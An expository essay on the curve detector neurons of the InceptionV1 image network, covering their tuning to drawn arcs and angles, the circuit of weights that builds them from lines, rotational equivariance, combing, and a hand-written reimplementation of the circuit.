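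This kind of fragility therefore doesn't distinguish the curve neurons from biological ones. It seems more reasonable to keep calling both of them detectors than to drop the word, as a sceptic might. "Detector" would then describe how a neuron responds to most stimuli, which the heatmaps support, without guaranteeing its response to any one image.

### Colour, fill and angles

The generality claim also includes the idea that the neurons ignore colour and brightness. The group tested this by drawing arcs in different colours and shades, and by filling in the curved shapes. These changes had little effect on the neurons' responses. The filled shapes are a useful control because their boundary is a single edge, while a thin curved line has an edge on each side. A neuron that responds to both can detect a curved line as well as the outline of an object.

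This result is consistent with the opposite hues on the two sides of the curve in the optimised images if colour contrast increases the response but is not necessary for it.

The neurons respond partially to straight edges, which are arcs of infinite radius, within a narrow band of orientations. This raises the more serious doubt that they may respond to any shape whose boundary runs in the right direction, not only to arcs. Nobody can draw every possible shape, so the group tested angles, which change direction overall as arcs do but consist of two straight sides and a corner.

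In the heatmap for angles, the responses formed two distinct lines. The group's explanation was that each line marks the drawings in which one side of the angle runs along the tangent of the neuron's preferred curve. Let the two sides run in the directions $\psi - \beta$ and $\psi + \beta$, where $\psi$ is the orientation of the whole angle and $2\beta$ is the turn at the corner. If the neuron prefers the direction $\theta$, one side matches it when

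$$\psi = \theta + \beta,$$

and the other matches when $\psi = \theta - \beta$. With a sharp corner these two orientations are far apart. With a shallow one they nearly coincide, and the angle resembles a gentle arc. The strongest responses occurred where the two lines touched, at the angle most similar to a curve with the neuron's preferred orientation. There was also a weaker set of responses, where a side again lay along the tangent but the half of the angle that inhibits the neuron faced outwards.

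The group then drew a series of shapes that changed in steps from an angle to an arc. The strongest response rose with each step. The space between the two lines also gradually filled in, until the pattern became the triangle seen with arcs. The space filled in because a rounded corner contains all the directions that a sharp corner skips.

Rounding the corner raised the peak, which is good evidence that the neurons respond to curvature as well as direction. If they responded only to a boundary in the right direction, the peak should not have risen. The response is also a matter of degree, since arcs excite the neurons more than angles do. Nothing in the series suggests that they respond to an unrelated category. Drawn shapes can't settle how much straight edges contribute to a neuron's output on photographs, though, because the experimenter chooses how often each shape appears.

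### Curve neurons in four layers

Whole families of neurons are hard to compare when each neuron has its own heatmap. Cammarata suggested a more compact plot, the radial tuning curve, in which the direction from the centre gives the orientation of the drawn curve and the distance from the centre gives the response. A neuron that responds to a narrow range of orientations appears as a single petal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reproduces the plot for learned features in a vision transformer, a non-convolutional network that processes an image as a set of patches.

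The group used radial tuning curves to compare curve neurons in four successive layers of InceptionV1. In conv2d2 they found two types. Concentric curve neurons respond to several small curves at the same orientation with increasing radii. The group believed these neurons help later neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii. Combed edge neurons respond to a line with several shorter lines protruding from it at right angles. The network uses them to build later curve detectors, and they contribute to the combing effect.

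On the radial plot, the conv2d2 neurons have a main petal and a weaker response 180 degrees away, which the group called an echo. The curve neurons in 3a look much like those in 3b but still have echoes. In 3b the echoes are gone because the weights from 3a cancel them.

The position of the echo can be explained by geometry. An arc that opens upwards becomes one that opens downwards when turned by 180 degrees, but both are horizontal at their midpoints. A neuron that detected only the direction at the midpoint would respond to them equally. We would expect a weak echo if the neuron also detects which way the arc bends, and so responds more strongly to one of them. The loss of the echo in 3b then means that neurons there distinguish curves from lines more sharply than those in earlier layers.

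Several neurons in 4a, the first layer with neurons for three-dimensional geometry, respond to drawn arcs, but the researchers thought it was better to describe them as detectors of particular objects. Many are in the layer's 5×5 branch, which seems to specialise in three-dimensional shapes.

The clearest example is 4a:406. On the radial plot it appears to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. In dataset examples, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the group described it as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. A tilted circular rim looks like an ellipse, whose outline curves in several directions, and this may explain the extra responses.

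The group used 4a:406 to illustrate how subjective interpretation can be. People usually think of a curve and a coffee cup as different kinds of thing, and they are separate in most of the network. In 4a, a researcher has to judge which description fits better.

From drawn arcs alone, a researcher would probably have classified 4a:406 as a curve detector with an unexplained second function. The photographs suggested a different and simpler description. The group did not sort photographs by hand for the nine 3b neurons other than 3b:379, so there is less evidence against a similar mistake for those nine. Their clean radial plots make such a mistake less likely, since the extra peaks of 4a:406 were a sign that something was wrong.

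### Gaps between the ten neurons

The gaps in the curve detector family are easiest to see in the radial tuning curve for 3b, which has ten clean petals. The two large gaps are at the top and the smaller ones are at the bottom.

The effect of a gap depends on the width of the petals. As an invented example, suppose that each neuron's response falls off as $e^{-d^2/2s^2}$, where $d$ is the distance in degrees from its preferred orientation and $s$ is 20. At 45 degrees the response is 8% of the peak, roughly in line with 3b:379's responses to photographs.

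| Spacing between neighbouring neurons | Response of each to an arc halfway between them |
|---|---|
| 36 degrees (even spacing) | 67% of the peak |
| 60 degrees | 32% |
| 80 degrees | 14% |

A gap therefore weakens the family's response to some orientations but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. This may be why the group said, based on the joint tuning curve, in which each neuron starts to fire as another stops, that the family spans all orientations, while the radial plot of the same family shows obvious gaps. The family may respond little more to a curve whose orientation falls in a gap than to a straight edge or a flawed curve at a better orientation.

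The double curve neurons only partly fill the gaps. A neuron such as 3b:359, which Gorton later broke down into separate features, cannot by itself indicate which of its two orientations is present. A later layer would have to combine its output with that of other neurons to distinguish the two orientations.

The group placed neurons with two preferred orientations in a separate family, the double curve neurons, so the ten curve detectors that remained were bound to look purer than the layer's curve-related neurons as a whole. The purity claim may well be true of those ten, but it does not show that 3b represents each curve orientation with its own neuron.

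### What drawings leave out

A heatmap shows only the effects of properties that someone chose to vary. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, tested the idea that every classic tuning curve is a slice through a tuning landscape with many more dimensions. They started from images optimised to excite a biological neuron, then mapped how its response changed across similar images that a generative model could produce. Because their method starts from images that strongly excite the neuron, it depends less on an experimenter's guess about what the neuron detects.

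Tests with drawn arcs depend heavily on a prior guess about what a neuron detects. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* needed a set of images that would make its neurons fire before it could plot their tuning curves. The same was true of the curve neurons, for which optimised images and photographs had already suggested what to draw. If 3b:379 also responded weakly to some unrelated texture, no grid of arcs and angles would reveal it. The grid also misses combing, which the researchers noticed in the optimised images, because a heatmap of radius against orientation has no axis for it.

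The drawings are also much simpler than the images the network learned from. In a photograph, a curve is usually surrounded by texture and other edges, some of which may inhibit the neuron, and part of the curve may be hidden. A strong response to a clean arc shows that an arc alone can activate the neuron strongly, but not how often the neuron detects similar arcs in cluttered scenes or fires when there is no arc. One could paste arcs of known radius and orientation into photographs and measure how far the response falls as the background becomes busier.

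## How the weights build a curve detector from lines

Tests with images cover only the images that someone thinks to try. But anything in a photograph that changes the output of 3b:379 has to act through the weights leading into it, so someone who understood all of those weights would know every kind of input that could make it fire. Studying the weights can also distinguish mechanisms that behave alike. For example, high-low frequency detectors could have acquired their preferred orientations in at least two ways, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* used the weights to find out which one InceptionV1 had learned.

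Researchers had seldom tried to interpret weights beyond the first layer. First-layer weights connect to the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so a program can display them as small pictures. Deeper weights connect one neuron to another, and the numbers mean little until a researcher knows what both neurons respond to. For this reason Olah, in his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, put understanding the neurons before understanding the weights between them. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, believed that nobody before the circuits project had mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. They pointed out that neuroscientists who map a brain's wiring learn which cells connect, but not how strongly or with what sign.

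### Reading a weight

The weights from 3a to the 5×5 filters of 3b have four indices: horizontal offset, vertical offset, 3a neuron and 3b neuron. For any pair of neurons, one from each layer, the weights form a 5×5 grid, the $W_{a\to b}(i,j)$ of the convolution formula. Each cell corresponds to a position relative to the centre of the 3b neuron's field. The 3a neuron's pattern at that position excites the 3b neuron if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

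Here is an invented grid:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 & 3 & 2 & 0\\ 2 & 0 & -1 & 0 & 2\\ 1 & -1 & -1 & -1 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

If the earlier neuron has an activation of 10 in the middle of the top row, it adds 30 to the later neuron's pre-activation. The same activation two rows lower subtracts 10. An activation of 10 in all seven cells with positive weights adds 130. Those cells form an arch, so the later neuron responds most when the earlier neuron's pattern occurs along the whole arch.

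Neighbouring positions in 3a are 8 pixels apart in the photograph, so the centres of the grid's first and last columns are 32 pixels apart. Each 3a neuron responds to a patch up to 59 pixels wide, so neighbouring patches overlap heavily. Adding 32 to 59 gives the 91-pixel receptive field of 3b.

The 5×5 branch has a 32-neuron bottleneck, so each of these grids is a product of two sets of learned weights. *Visualizing Weights* calls these products expanded weights. The 32 intermediate neurons are often polysemantic because they compress so much information, so it is usually easier to skip them and look at the wider layer before them. The ten curve neurons have 10 × 256 × 25 = 64,000 expanded weights from 3a. These are computed from only about 16,000 learned weights (256 × 32 in the first step and 32 × 25 × 10 in the second), so they can't all vary independently.

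### Edges, lines and early curves

The circuit begins with the Gabor filters of conv2d0. Each responds to an edge at one orientation, in roughly one position, with the dark part on a particular side. The filters nearly always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other, so one filter in each pair responds to edges that the other misses.

A neuron in conv2d1 can give positive weights to both members of a pair. Its 1×1 filter has a single weight for each earlier neuron and cannot weight positions differently, so it adds their weighted outputs. The sum responds to an edge at that orientation whichever side is dark, even if the edge shifts slightly. The curve neurons' invariance to brightness probably begins with this step.

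The network starts arranging edges in space in conv2d2, which has 3×3 filters. About a quarter of the layer's 192 neurons respond more strongly to a single longer line than to a Gabor pattern. A line neuron has positive weights from edge neurons of its own orientation at successive points along the line. Tiny curve neurons there have similar weights, except that the edge orientation turns slightly from one point to the next. Both types still fire moderately for incomplete versions of their pattern, such as a small curve tangent to the line. Proto-lines, the intermediate stage between Gabor filters and lines, feed into both lines and early curves.

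At each of these steps, a family of neurons has positive weights along the tangent of the shape it helps to build. The tangent is the direction in which a curve runs at a given point. For example, horizontal line neurons in conv2d2 excite an early curve detector for arches in 3a at the top of the arch, where the curve runs horizontally. Neurons for lines that rise to the right excite it on the left shoulder, and neurons for lines that fall to the right excite it on the right shoulder.

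Olah and colleagues found that a change of colour across a line also excites the line neuron, while a change in the perpendicular direction inhibits it. Curve neurons may inherit their preference for opposite hues on the two sides of a curve from these inputs. The contributor notes to *Curve Circuits* describe shape neurons that take input from increasingly sophisticated texture and colour neurons in successive layers. The notes also credit Cammarata with studying the line families in detail, finding a type called cliff lines, and tracing how the circuit uses them.

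### From early curves to the curves of 3b

The ten neurons in 3b take their main input from the lines and early curves of 3a. Olah and colleagues displayed the grid of weights from an early curve to a 3b curve with the same orientation. The strong positive weights form the shape of the curve that the 3b neuron detects, and small negative or zero weights surround them. The 3b neuron therefore adds up evidence that a short curve with the right orientation occurs at each point along a longer one.

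An arc's direction changes only a little across the 32 pixels that the grid covers. By the same geometry as for the drawn arcs, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels turns through only about 31 degrees over that distance. An early curve neuron tolerates some misalignment, so the same neuron can serve at every point along the arc and responds reasonably well at both ends.

When an early curve's orientation is similar but not identical to that of the curve being detected, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the arc where the two curves align better. For an arch, an early curve turned slightly anticlockwise matches the left shoulder better than the right, so its larger weights should be on the left.

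Early curves with the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the arc, so a bowl-shaped curve lowers an arch neuron's pre-activation. This agrees with the photographs of 3b:379, where clear curves facing the wrong way gave the lowest values.

### A toy example with three line units

This example is much simpler than the real circuit. Three line units sit at the left, centre and right of an arch and prefer tangents of +30, 0 and −30 degrees, where a positive angle means a line that rises to the right. Each unit responds to a line segment with strength $\cos 2d$, where $d$ is the difference between the segment's direction and the unit's preferred direction. The factor of 2 is there because a line looks the same after half a turn. A response of 1 means a perfect match, and −1 means a perpendicular segment.

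A curve unit adds the three responses with weights of 1. For the matching arch, every angle difference is zero and the sum is 3. For a horizontal line, the outer units are each 30 degrees off and respond with $\cos 60° = 0.5$, so the sum is 2. For the opposed arc (a bowl), the outer units are each 60 degrees off and respond with $\cos 120° = -0.5$, so the sum is 0. A bias of −2 leaves the arch at 1, the line at 0 and the bowl at −2, so only the arch produces output after the ReLU.

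The same sum works for other shapes. Suppose a curve passes under all three units with tangents $\delta + \theta$, $\delta$ and $\delta - \theta$, so that $\delta$ is its overall tilt and $\theta$ measures how much it bends. The sum is

$$S = \cos 2\delta\,\bigl(1 + 2\cos 2(\theta - 30°)\bigr).$$

For a straight line, $\theta$ is zero and $S = 2\cos 2\delta$, which never exceeds 2, so the bias keeps the unit from responding to straight lines at any tilt. A flatter arch with $\theta = 15°$ and a tighter one with $\theta = 45°$ both give 2.73, so the unit responds to a range of radii. It responds to the matching arch up to a tilt of about 24 degrees. The real neurons behaved similarly in the tests with drawn arcs, except that they also responded weakly to straight edges.

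This arithmetic suggests why curve detectors respond weakly to lines. A line excites the centre unit fully and the outer units partly, so its total before the bias is two thirds of the arch's, and a slightly less negative bias would let the neuron respond weakly to it. The weights also support the group's description of these responses as a by-product of computing curvature, because tangent lines are among the inputs that excite a curve neuron.

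*From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape* proposes a similar construction to explain how people perceive contours. Each arc detector, or "arclet", consists of three Gabor filters lying on a common circle. The model uses six sizes, and each size has six turning angles in each direction, plus an angle of zero, which amounts to a straight line. InceptionV1 learned a comparable structure while being trained to name objects, although it combines lines with early curves and is not limited to three positions.

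### Inhibition and the missing echo

The toy example allows line units to give negative responses, which the ReLU prevents in real neurons. With a ReLU, the bowl's outer units each contribute 0 instead of −0.5, so the bowl's sum rises to 1. A blank image still gives 0. An arch unit with only positive weights would therefore have a higher pre-activation for a bowl than for a blank image, which is the reverse of what 3b:379 does.

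Adding two line units with weights of −1 fixes this. The left unit responds most strongly to lines at −30 degrees and the right unit to lines at +30 degrees, which are the bowl's tangents at those positions.

| Image | Sum with positive weights only | Sum with the two inhibitory units added |
|---|---|---|
| Matching arch | 3 | 3 |
| Horizontal line | 2 | 1 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 |
| Opposed arc (bowl) | 1 | −1 |

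The opposed arc now scores lowest, as it did in the photographs that the group sorted by activation. Inhibition also doubles the margin between the arch and the line, from 1 to 2.

*Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* makes this point about circuit research in general. It argues that explanations that build a curve from line segments, an eye from curves, and a rabbit detector from ears, eyes and legs are fundamentally incomplete because they leave out inhibition, even though negative weights make up half of the learned weights in a typical deep network. The objection applies to the short explanation that lines combine into curves. It applies less to the circuit that Olah and colleagues described, which includes inhibition by opposed curves. However, opposed curves are unlikely to account for all the negative weights into the curve neurons.

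Inhibition by opposed curves also explains how the echo, a weaker response to the opposite curve, disappears between 3a and 3b. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an arch neuron in 3a responds with 10 to an arch and 3 to a bowl, and that a bowl neuron does the reverse. A 3b arch neuron has a weight of +1 from the arch neuron and −1 from the bowl neuron. An arch produces 10 − 3 = 7, and a bowl produces 3 − 10 = −7, which the ReLU turns into zero. A straight line that excites both 3a neurons equally also produces zero.

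A bias of −3 in the 3b neuron would give the same outputs for the two arcs, 7 and 0, without any negative weight. But it would fail when the contrast of the image changed. If the 3a responses doubled, a bowl would produce 6 before the bias, leaving an echo of 3 after it. If they fell to three tenths of their original strength, an arch would produce 3, and the bias would remove it. Subtracting the opposed neuron's response works in both cases because the two responses grow and shrink together.

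### The same circuit in many orientations

Each of the ten curve neurons has its own weights, and so do the lines and early curves that feed them. Across all five layers the curve circuit involves around 50,000 parameters. A person could not hold so many numbers in mind, but most of them follow a repeating pattern. Let $R$ be a rotation, $Ra$ the neuron that detects the rotated version of $a$'s pattern, and $R(i,j)$ the rotated position in the grid. The weights are rotationally equivariant if

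$$W_{Ra\to Rb}(R(i,j)) = W_{a\to b}(i,j).$$

If an early arch neuron excites a late arch neuron along the top of the grid, then the early neuron for curves turned by 90 degrees excites the late neuron for those curves along the side. Apart from this rotation, the weights depend only on the relative orientation of the two neurons. Olah and colleagues compare this to finding the same function copied many times in a computer program. A reader who recognises the copies has to understand the function only once.

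According to one summary of the research, equivariance reduces what there is to understand by a factor of about fifty, leaving the equivalent of around a thousand parameters. This can only be a rough figure. If ten neurons are rotated copies of one another, rotation divides the number of separate weights by ten, so the other factor of five must come from elsewhere. An arc is symmetrical about its own axis, which could save a factor of two, and the tangent rule recurs in every layer, which could account for some of the rest.

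Olah and colleagues demonstrated the symmetry on four curve neurons at right angles to one another, which they said they chose for their clean weights and even spacing. This choice makes the symmetry look more exact than a wider sample might. Ten neurons spaced evenly at 36 degrees would include no two that were 90 degrees apart, so four at right angles can be found only because the family is irregularly spaced. Quarter turns are also the easiest case because they map a square grid exactly onto itself. A 36-degree turn moves the cell two steps to the right of the centre to a point 1.6 steps across and 1.2 steps up, which falls between cells. Even a perfectly symmetrical circuit could therefore satisfy the equation only approximately at such angles.

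The family's symmetry also has gaps where a rotated copy is missing, and Olah and colleagues warn that a neuron may be wired slightly differently from the others or have some small exception of its own. This matters for the purity claim because Cammarata sorted photographs only for 3b:379. The rotated weights are a good reason to expect the same result for the other nine neurons as far as the main inputs go, but one of them could still have a minor second function that comes from weights outside the shared pattern.

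A theorem in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) offers a partial explanation for why such symmetry should appear without anyone designing it. If a network's overall input-output function is equivariant, then under an assumption about how far that function determines the parameters, some choice of parameters computes the same function with every layer equivariant too. InceptionV1 doesn't quite meet the condition of overall equivariance, because nobody trained it to classify a photograph identically after rotation, and most photographs show objects the right way up. The condition is more plausible for small patches, in which edges and curves occur at every angle. This fits what Olah and colleagues saw in the network, where rotated copies are common in the early layers and left-right mirror pairs, such as dog snouts facing either way, become more common in the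 middle layers.

### Combing

The combing seen in the optimised images, a slight preference for short lines across the curve, appears in the curve detectors of many models, including some trained on Places365, a set of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. Line neurons and detectors for other shapes derived from lines show it too. Combing may also occur in biological neurons. When another team ran a process similar to feature visualization on a neuron in area V4 of a macaque's visual cortex, one of the images that excited it most was a circular shape with lines sticking out. The OpenAI group called this weak evidence, and a single neuron can't show that combing is common in the brain.

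The group listed several explanations for combing without a clear favourite. Important curves in the modern world often come with perpendicular lines, such as wheel spokes or the marks on a clock face, and combing might be useful because these lines help to confirm the curve. This explanation is harder to apply to ordinary line neurons, which have no equally obvious example, although fences and rulers might qualify. Combing might also help the network detect fur. ImageNet has many dogs, so InceptionV1 could well learn this, but combing also appears in models trained on scenes, which counts against fur as the main cause. A further proposal is that a curve neuron responds to a strong change of orientation between the curve and its surroundings, and perpendicular lines differ more from the curve's direction than a plain background does.

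Combing may instead be a by-product of how the network builds lines and curves. A line neuron has to distinguish a single strong line from a texture of parallel stripes, and it seems to do this through weak inhibition from parallel lines on either side. With direct negative weights, a very strong texture could inhibit the neuron without limit. The network could limit this inhibition by giving positive weights to perpendicular edge neurons beside the line. Edge neurons in conv2d1 are already inhibited by perpendicular lines in conv2d0, so parallel stripes would suppress these perpendicular neurons and remove only the excitation they supply.

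As an invented example, suppose a perpendicular neuron outputs 5 on a plain background and connects to the line neuron with a weight of 1. Parallel stripes can lower its output to 0, which reduces the line neuron's input by 5, and stronger stripes can't reduce it further. If a parallel neuron were instead connected directly with a weight of −1, stripes that gave it an activation of 50 would reduce the line neuron's input by 50. But the perpendicular neuron also causes combing, because a perpendicular line that raises its output to 15 increases the line neuron's input by 10.

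This account fits the evidence that combing appears in both lines and curves, and in networks trained on different photographs, better than the others do, but it remains a conjecture. It depends on perpendicular neurons having some output when no perpendicular line is present, which a researcher could check directly. The group thought it was possible to remove combing from their curve-tracing prototype by editing the circuit. If the edited neurons detected curves as well as before but responded more to striped textures, that would be good evidence for the by-product explanation.

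### Small weights and unnamed neurons

The large weights support the claim that curves themselves cause curve neurons to fire, in a way that images alone cannot. The strongest inputs to a curve neuron are lines and curves, and none of them corresponds to the numerals on a clock. Later layers combine curve neurons to build circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. The same arrangement that turns small curves into a small circle in the early layers turns larger curves into a larger circle in 4a. These weights would make little sense if 3b:379 responded mainly to something that only accompanies curves.

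The purity claim is less secure. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights that suggested a second cause of firing, but they saw many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. For each neuron in these layers, they published only the weights from the 50 neurons in the previous layer with the strongest connections, which leaves out 206 of a curve neuron's 256 inputs in 3a. *Visualizing Weights* says that nobody knows how much the small weights matter, and suggests that polysemantic neurons are a reason to suspect they could matter a great deal.

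The danger depends on whether the small weights' contributions add up or cancel. As an invented example, suppose a curve makes 20 inputs each add 10 to the pre-activation, for a total of 200, and the other 236 inputs each add or subtract 1. If the signs of the small contributions are unrelated, they typically sum to about plus or minus 15, and the activation barely changes. If an unusual texture gave them all the same sign, they would add or subtract 236, more than the 200 from the curve. This kind of accumulation could contribute to the streaks in the heatmaps, where tiny changes to an arc produced large changes in activation.

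Interpreting a weight also depends on having labels for the neurons at both ends. Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Even a large weight from an unlabelled neuron is therefore little help in explaining what excites a curve neuron. Explaining how the curve neurons form is also not enough to show what the network does with them, because layer 4a takes input from them together with the 384 neurons in the other three branches of 3b.

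Expanded weights can also mislead because they leave out the ReLUs between layers. The neuron 3b:345 detects object boundaries, and it responds to a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction. Separate high-low frequency detectors in 3a respond to each direction, and a neuron such as conv2d2:89 excites some of them and inhibits others. These effects cancel when the weights are multiplied through 3a, so conv2d2:89 appears to have almost no influence on 3b:345, although its influence is strong for each direction. The same could happen in the curve circuit, since a horizontal line helps to excite both an early arch and an early bowl, which have opposite effects in 3b. Following the curve circuit one layer at a time is safer.

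Researchers can test their understanding of a circuit by predicting the effect of a change to its weights and then making the change. Olah gives an example from later in the network, where removing a neuron for animals with their heads and necks facing right made the network misclassify animals facing right. For the curve neurons, researchers could set all but the largest weights from 3a to zero and redraw the heatmaps. If the triangles remained but the streaks disappeared, the small weights would be a likely source of the fragility. Running the edited neuron on photographs would show how much of its ordinary output depends on inputs that nobody has explained.

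Later research on language models suggests that the difficulty is not only a shortage of time. When features share neurons, some weights between features can be side effects of that sharing rather than part of a useful computation. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these interference weights a central obstacle to explaining what a model does in general, not just on one example. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* adds that each polysemantic neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context, so nobody can simply read the weights one by one.

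One response is to train models whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of the weights in their language models to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They found small circuits with mostly straightforward links between natural concepts. This training removes the long tail of small weights, but it can't show how much the small weights contribute in InceptionV1, which was trained without that constraint.

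## A curve detector written by hand

If the group's account of the weights is right, someone who knows it should be able to write working weights without copying the trained ones. Chris Olah tried this with a small Python program that filled in the weights of a new network without any training. The network had hundreds of neurons over five layers, from edge filters up to curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* calls the result an "artificial artificial neural network". According to its contributor notes, Cammarata expanded on Olah's version for the article.

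In his talk on circuits, Olah cited the copy and the editing of circuits as evidence that the researchers weren't fooling themselves.

Olah and colleagues call the copy a "cleanroom reimplementation". In the software industry, this means that one team studies a rival's program and describes what it does, and a second team writes new code from the description alone. Here Olah did both jobs. He set the weights without looking at the trained ones, but he had already worked out from the trained ones how lines and edges combine into curve neurons. The exercise therefore shows that his knowledge of the circuit fits into a short set of rules, but not that a programmer who had never seen InceptionV1 would have arrived at the same rules.

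### From rules to weights

The main rule is the tangent rule from the trained circuit. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights along the tangent of the shape it detects. To apply the rule, a program must use a formula that gives the weight between any pair of neurons at any position in the grid.

The formula below is an illustration and not the group's code. Take a curve neuron that detects an arc of radius $r$ through the centre of its grid. For the cell at position $p$, let $\rho(p)$ be the distance from the cell to the arc, and let $\tau(p)$ be the direction of the tangent at the nearest point of the arc. A line neuron that prefers the direction $\phi$ then gets the weight

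$$W(p) = A\, e^{-\rho(p)^2/2s^2} \cos 2\bigl(\phi - \tau(p)\bigr).$$

The constant $A$ sets the overall strength, and $s$ sets how far from the arc a line can be and still contribute. The cosine is positive for lines that run roughly along the arc and negative for lines that cross it.

Suppose the neuron detects an arch with a radius of 60 pixels, $A$ is 1, $s$ is 8 pixels, and neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart, as in 3a. Two cells to the right of the centre, the arch has dropped by about 2 pixels and slopes downwards at 15 degrees. A line neuron tuned to that slope gets a weight of 0.97 there, a horizontal one gets 0.84 and a vertical one gets −0.84. Two cells above the centre, well off the arch, the horizontal line neuron gets only 0.14.

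For inputs from early curves, which look the same only after a full turn, the factor becomes $\cos(\phi - \nu(p))$, where $\phi$ is now the direction the early curve bulges and $\nu(p)$ is the direction the large arc bulges at $p$. This gives opposed curves negative weights, as in the trained network.

The program can make the rotated copies in a loop that runs the same formula for each orientation, with the arc turned to a new angle. The square grid causes less trouble here than it would if the program rotated finished weights, because the formula gives a value at any point and the program evaluates it again at each cell. With ten curve orientations, twelve line orientations and 25 cells, the loop produces 3,000 weights from the three numbers $A$, $r$ and $s$.

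### The comparison on drawn curves

The group compared how the hand-written and trained neurons responded to the same drawn arcs. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. *Zoom In* says the hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the originals, but neither phrase measures how close the match is.

Parts of this match are less informative than they look. The program sets each neuron's preferred orientation directly, so a peak at the right angle is almost guaranteed. The heatmap's triangular shape follows from the geometry of arcs for nearly any detector that responds when part of an arc runs in its preferred direction. It would be more impressive if the copy rejected straight edges and curves facing the wrong way to the same degree as 3b:379, because that depends on the balance between positive and negative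 weights. A detector that only adds up tangent lines responds too strongly to straight edges, and without inhibition it also responds to curves facing the wrong way.

The streaks in the heatmaps would also be worth comparing. If the copy has similar streaks, a likely cause is something the two networks share, such as a first layer whose filters move two pixels at a time. If the copy's triangles are smooth, the streaks probably come from small, irregular weights that training left in InceptionV1 and that the program's rules would not reproduce.

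### Colour and texture

According to one summary of the article, the hand-written copy detects curves but lacks the trained neurons' robustness to colours and textures. *Curve Detectors*, the 2020 article on the neurons' behaviour, describes the trained neurons as invariant to brightness, texture and colour.

A rule about shape could fail in this way if the copy's first layer measured only brightness, which programs commonly compute as 0.299 of the red value plus 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. A red berry with a red value of 200 has a brightness of 59.8, and a green leaf with a green value of 102 has a brightness of 59.9. A person would easily see the round edge of the berry against the leaf, but the copy would detect almost nothing there. A network whose first layer includes colour-contrast filters, as InceptionV1's does, can still detect the edge. The group's copy may fail for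 other reasons, but any copy needs the filters and combinations that handle such cases, and the tangent rule doesn't supply them.

Texture makes curves harder to detect. A curved boundary in a photograph may separate fur from grass, with many short edges on both sides running in every direction. Some of those edges excite a curve neuron and others inhibit it, so the neuron has to detect the overall boundary from a noisy sum. The trained shape neurons take input from texture and colour neurons as well as line neurons, which probably helps.

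The shortfall implies that some of the trained circuit serves invariance rather than shape, but not how much. The invariance may come from separate neurons that the copy leaves out. In that case the group's account of shape could be complete, and a programmer could add colour and texture families to the copy one at a time until it tolerated both. Alternatively, the invariance may depend on the exact values of the same weights that detect shape, or on the long tail of small weights whose role the group did not understand. Then the circuit has no clean division between shape and invariance, and the tangent rule describes it only roughly. Adding families to the copy would help distinguish these cases, because the copy would improve quickly in the first and slowly in the second.

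Detecting clean arcs on a plain background is much easier than detecting curves in varied photographs. The copy solves the easier problem, so it does not show that the group understood all of the circuit's roughly 50,000 parameters well enough to rewrite what they do.

The copy supports some of the group's four claims better than others. It supports causality, because it shows that lines and early curves are enough to produce the response to an arc. Its evidence for generality covers a range of radii but not changes of colour or texture. It can't support the family claim, because the program builds the neurons as rotated copies. It can't support purity either, because a neuron with only curve-related inputs has no second function, and that isn't evidence about a trained neuron with many other inputs.

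### From a working copy to an understood network

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, the philosopher Rabiza (2026) draws on an account of how scientists explain biological mechanisms. Scientists break a system into parts (decomposition), work out which part does what (localization), and sometimes assemble what they have learned into a working model (recomposition). Rabiza treats the hand-written network as a recomposition, and takes its success as a sign that the decomposition reflects how InceptionV1 is organised.

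A person wrote down rules that determine the copy's weights, and the copy responds to drawn arcs much as the trained neurons do. It follows that the rules are enough to produce that response, and that the person understands an algorithm for detecting clean curves. To conclude that the person also understands InceptionV1's algorithm, we would have to assume that two networks with similar responses to drawn arcs must compute them in a similar way.

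This further premise is false. The three-filter arc detectors in *From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape* have no layer of early curves, but someone could tune such a detector to one orientation and a range of radii, and its heatmap might look much like that of 3b:379. In InceptionV1, the learned features that Gorton extracted from the layer also respond to drawn arcs within a narrow range of orientations, although each feature is a combination of neurons.

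Two detectors can also give the same output on drawn arcs but different outputs on photographs. The plain detector is the toy curve unit with three line units under an arch, weights of 1 and a bias of −2. The combing detector has the same weights and bias, plus a weight of 0.2 from each of three units that respond to short lines just inside the arch and perpendicular to it. A drawn arch on an empty background has no such lines, so those units don't activate and the two detectors give the same output. The top of a bicycle wheel has spokes in those positions, so the combing detector responds to it more strongly.

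| Image | Input from lines along the arch | Input from crossing lines | Plain detector | Combing detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn arch | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Faint drawn arch (60% strength) | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear wheel rim with spokes | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Faint wheel rim with spokes | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two detectors is realistic. The trained curve neurons respond to perpendicular lines, and a copy written from the tangent rule alone would not. Tests with clean arcs would not reveal this difference, however many radii and orientations they covered. Photographs of wheels with faint rims would reveal it, because only the trained neurons would fire.

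### The reply that the design came from the weights

The group can reasonably reply that Olah based his curve detector on what they had learned from the trained weights. *Zoom In* lists the reading of those weights as a separate argument that the neurons detect curves. On this view the copy matches InceptionV1 in both structure and behaviour, which few algorithms would do and the three-filter detector does not.

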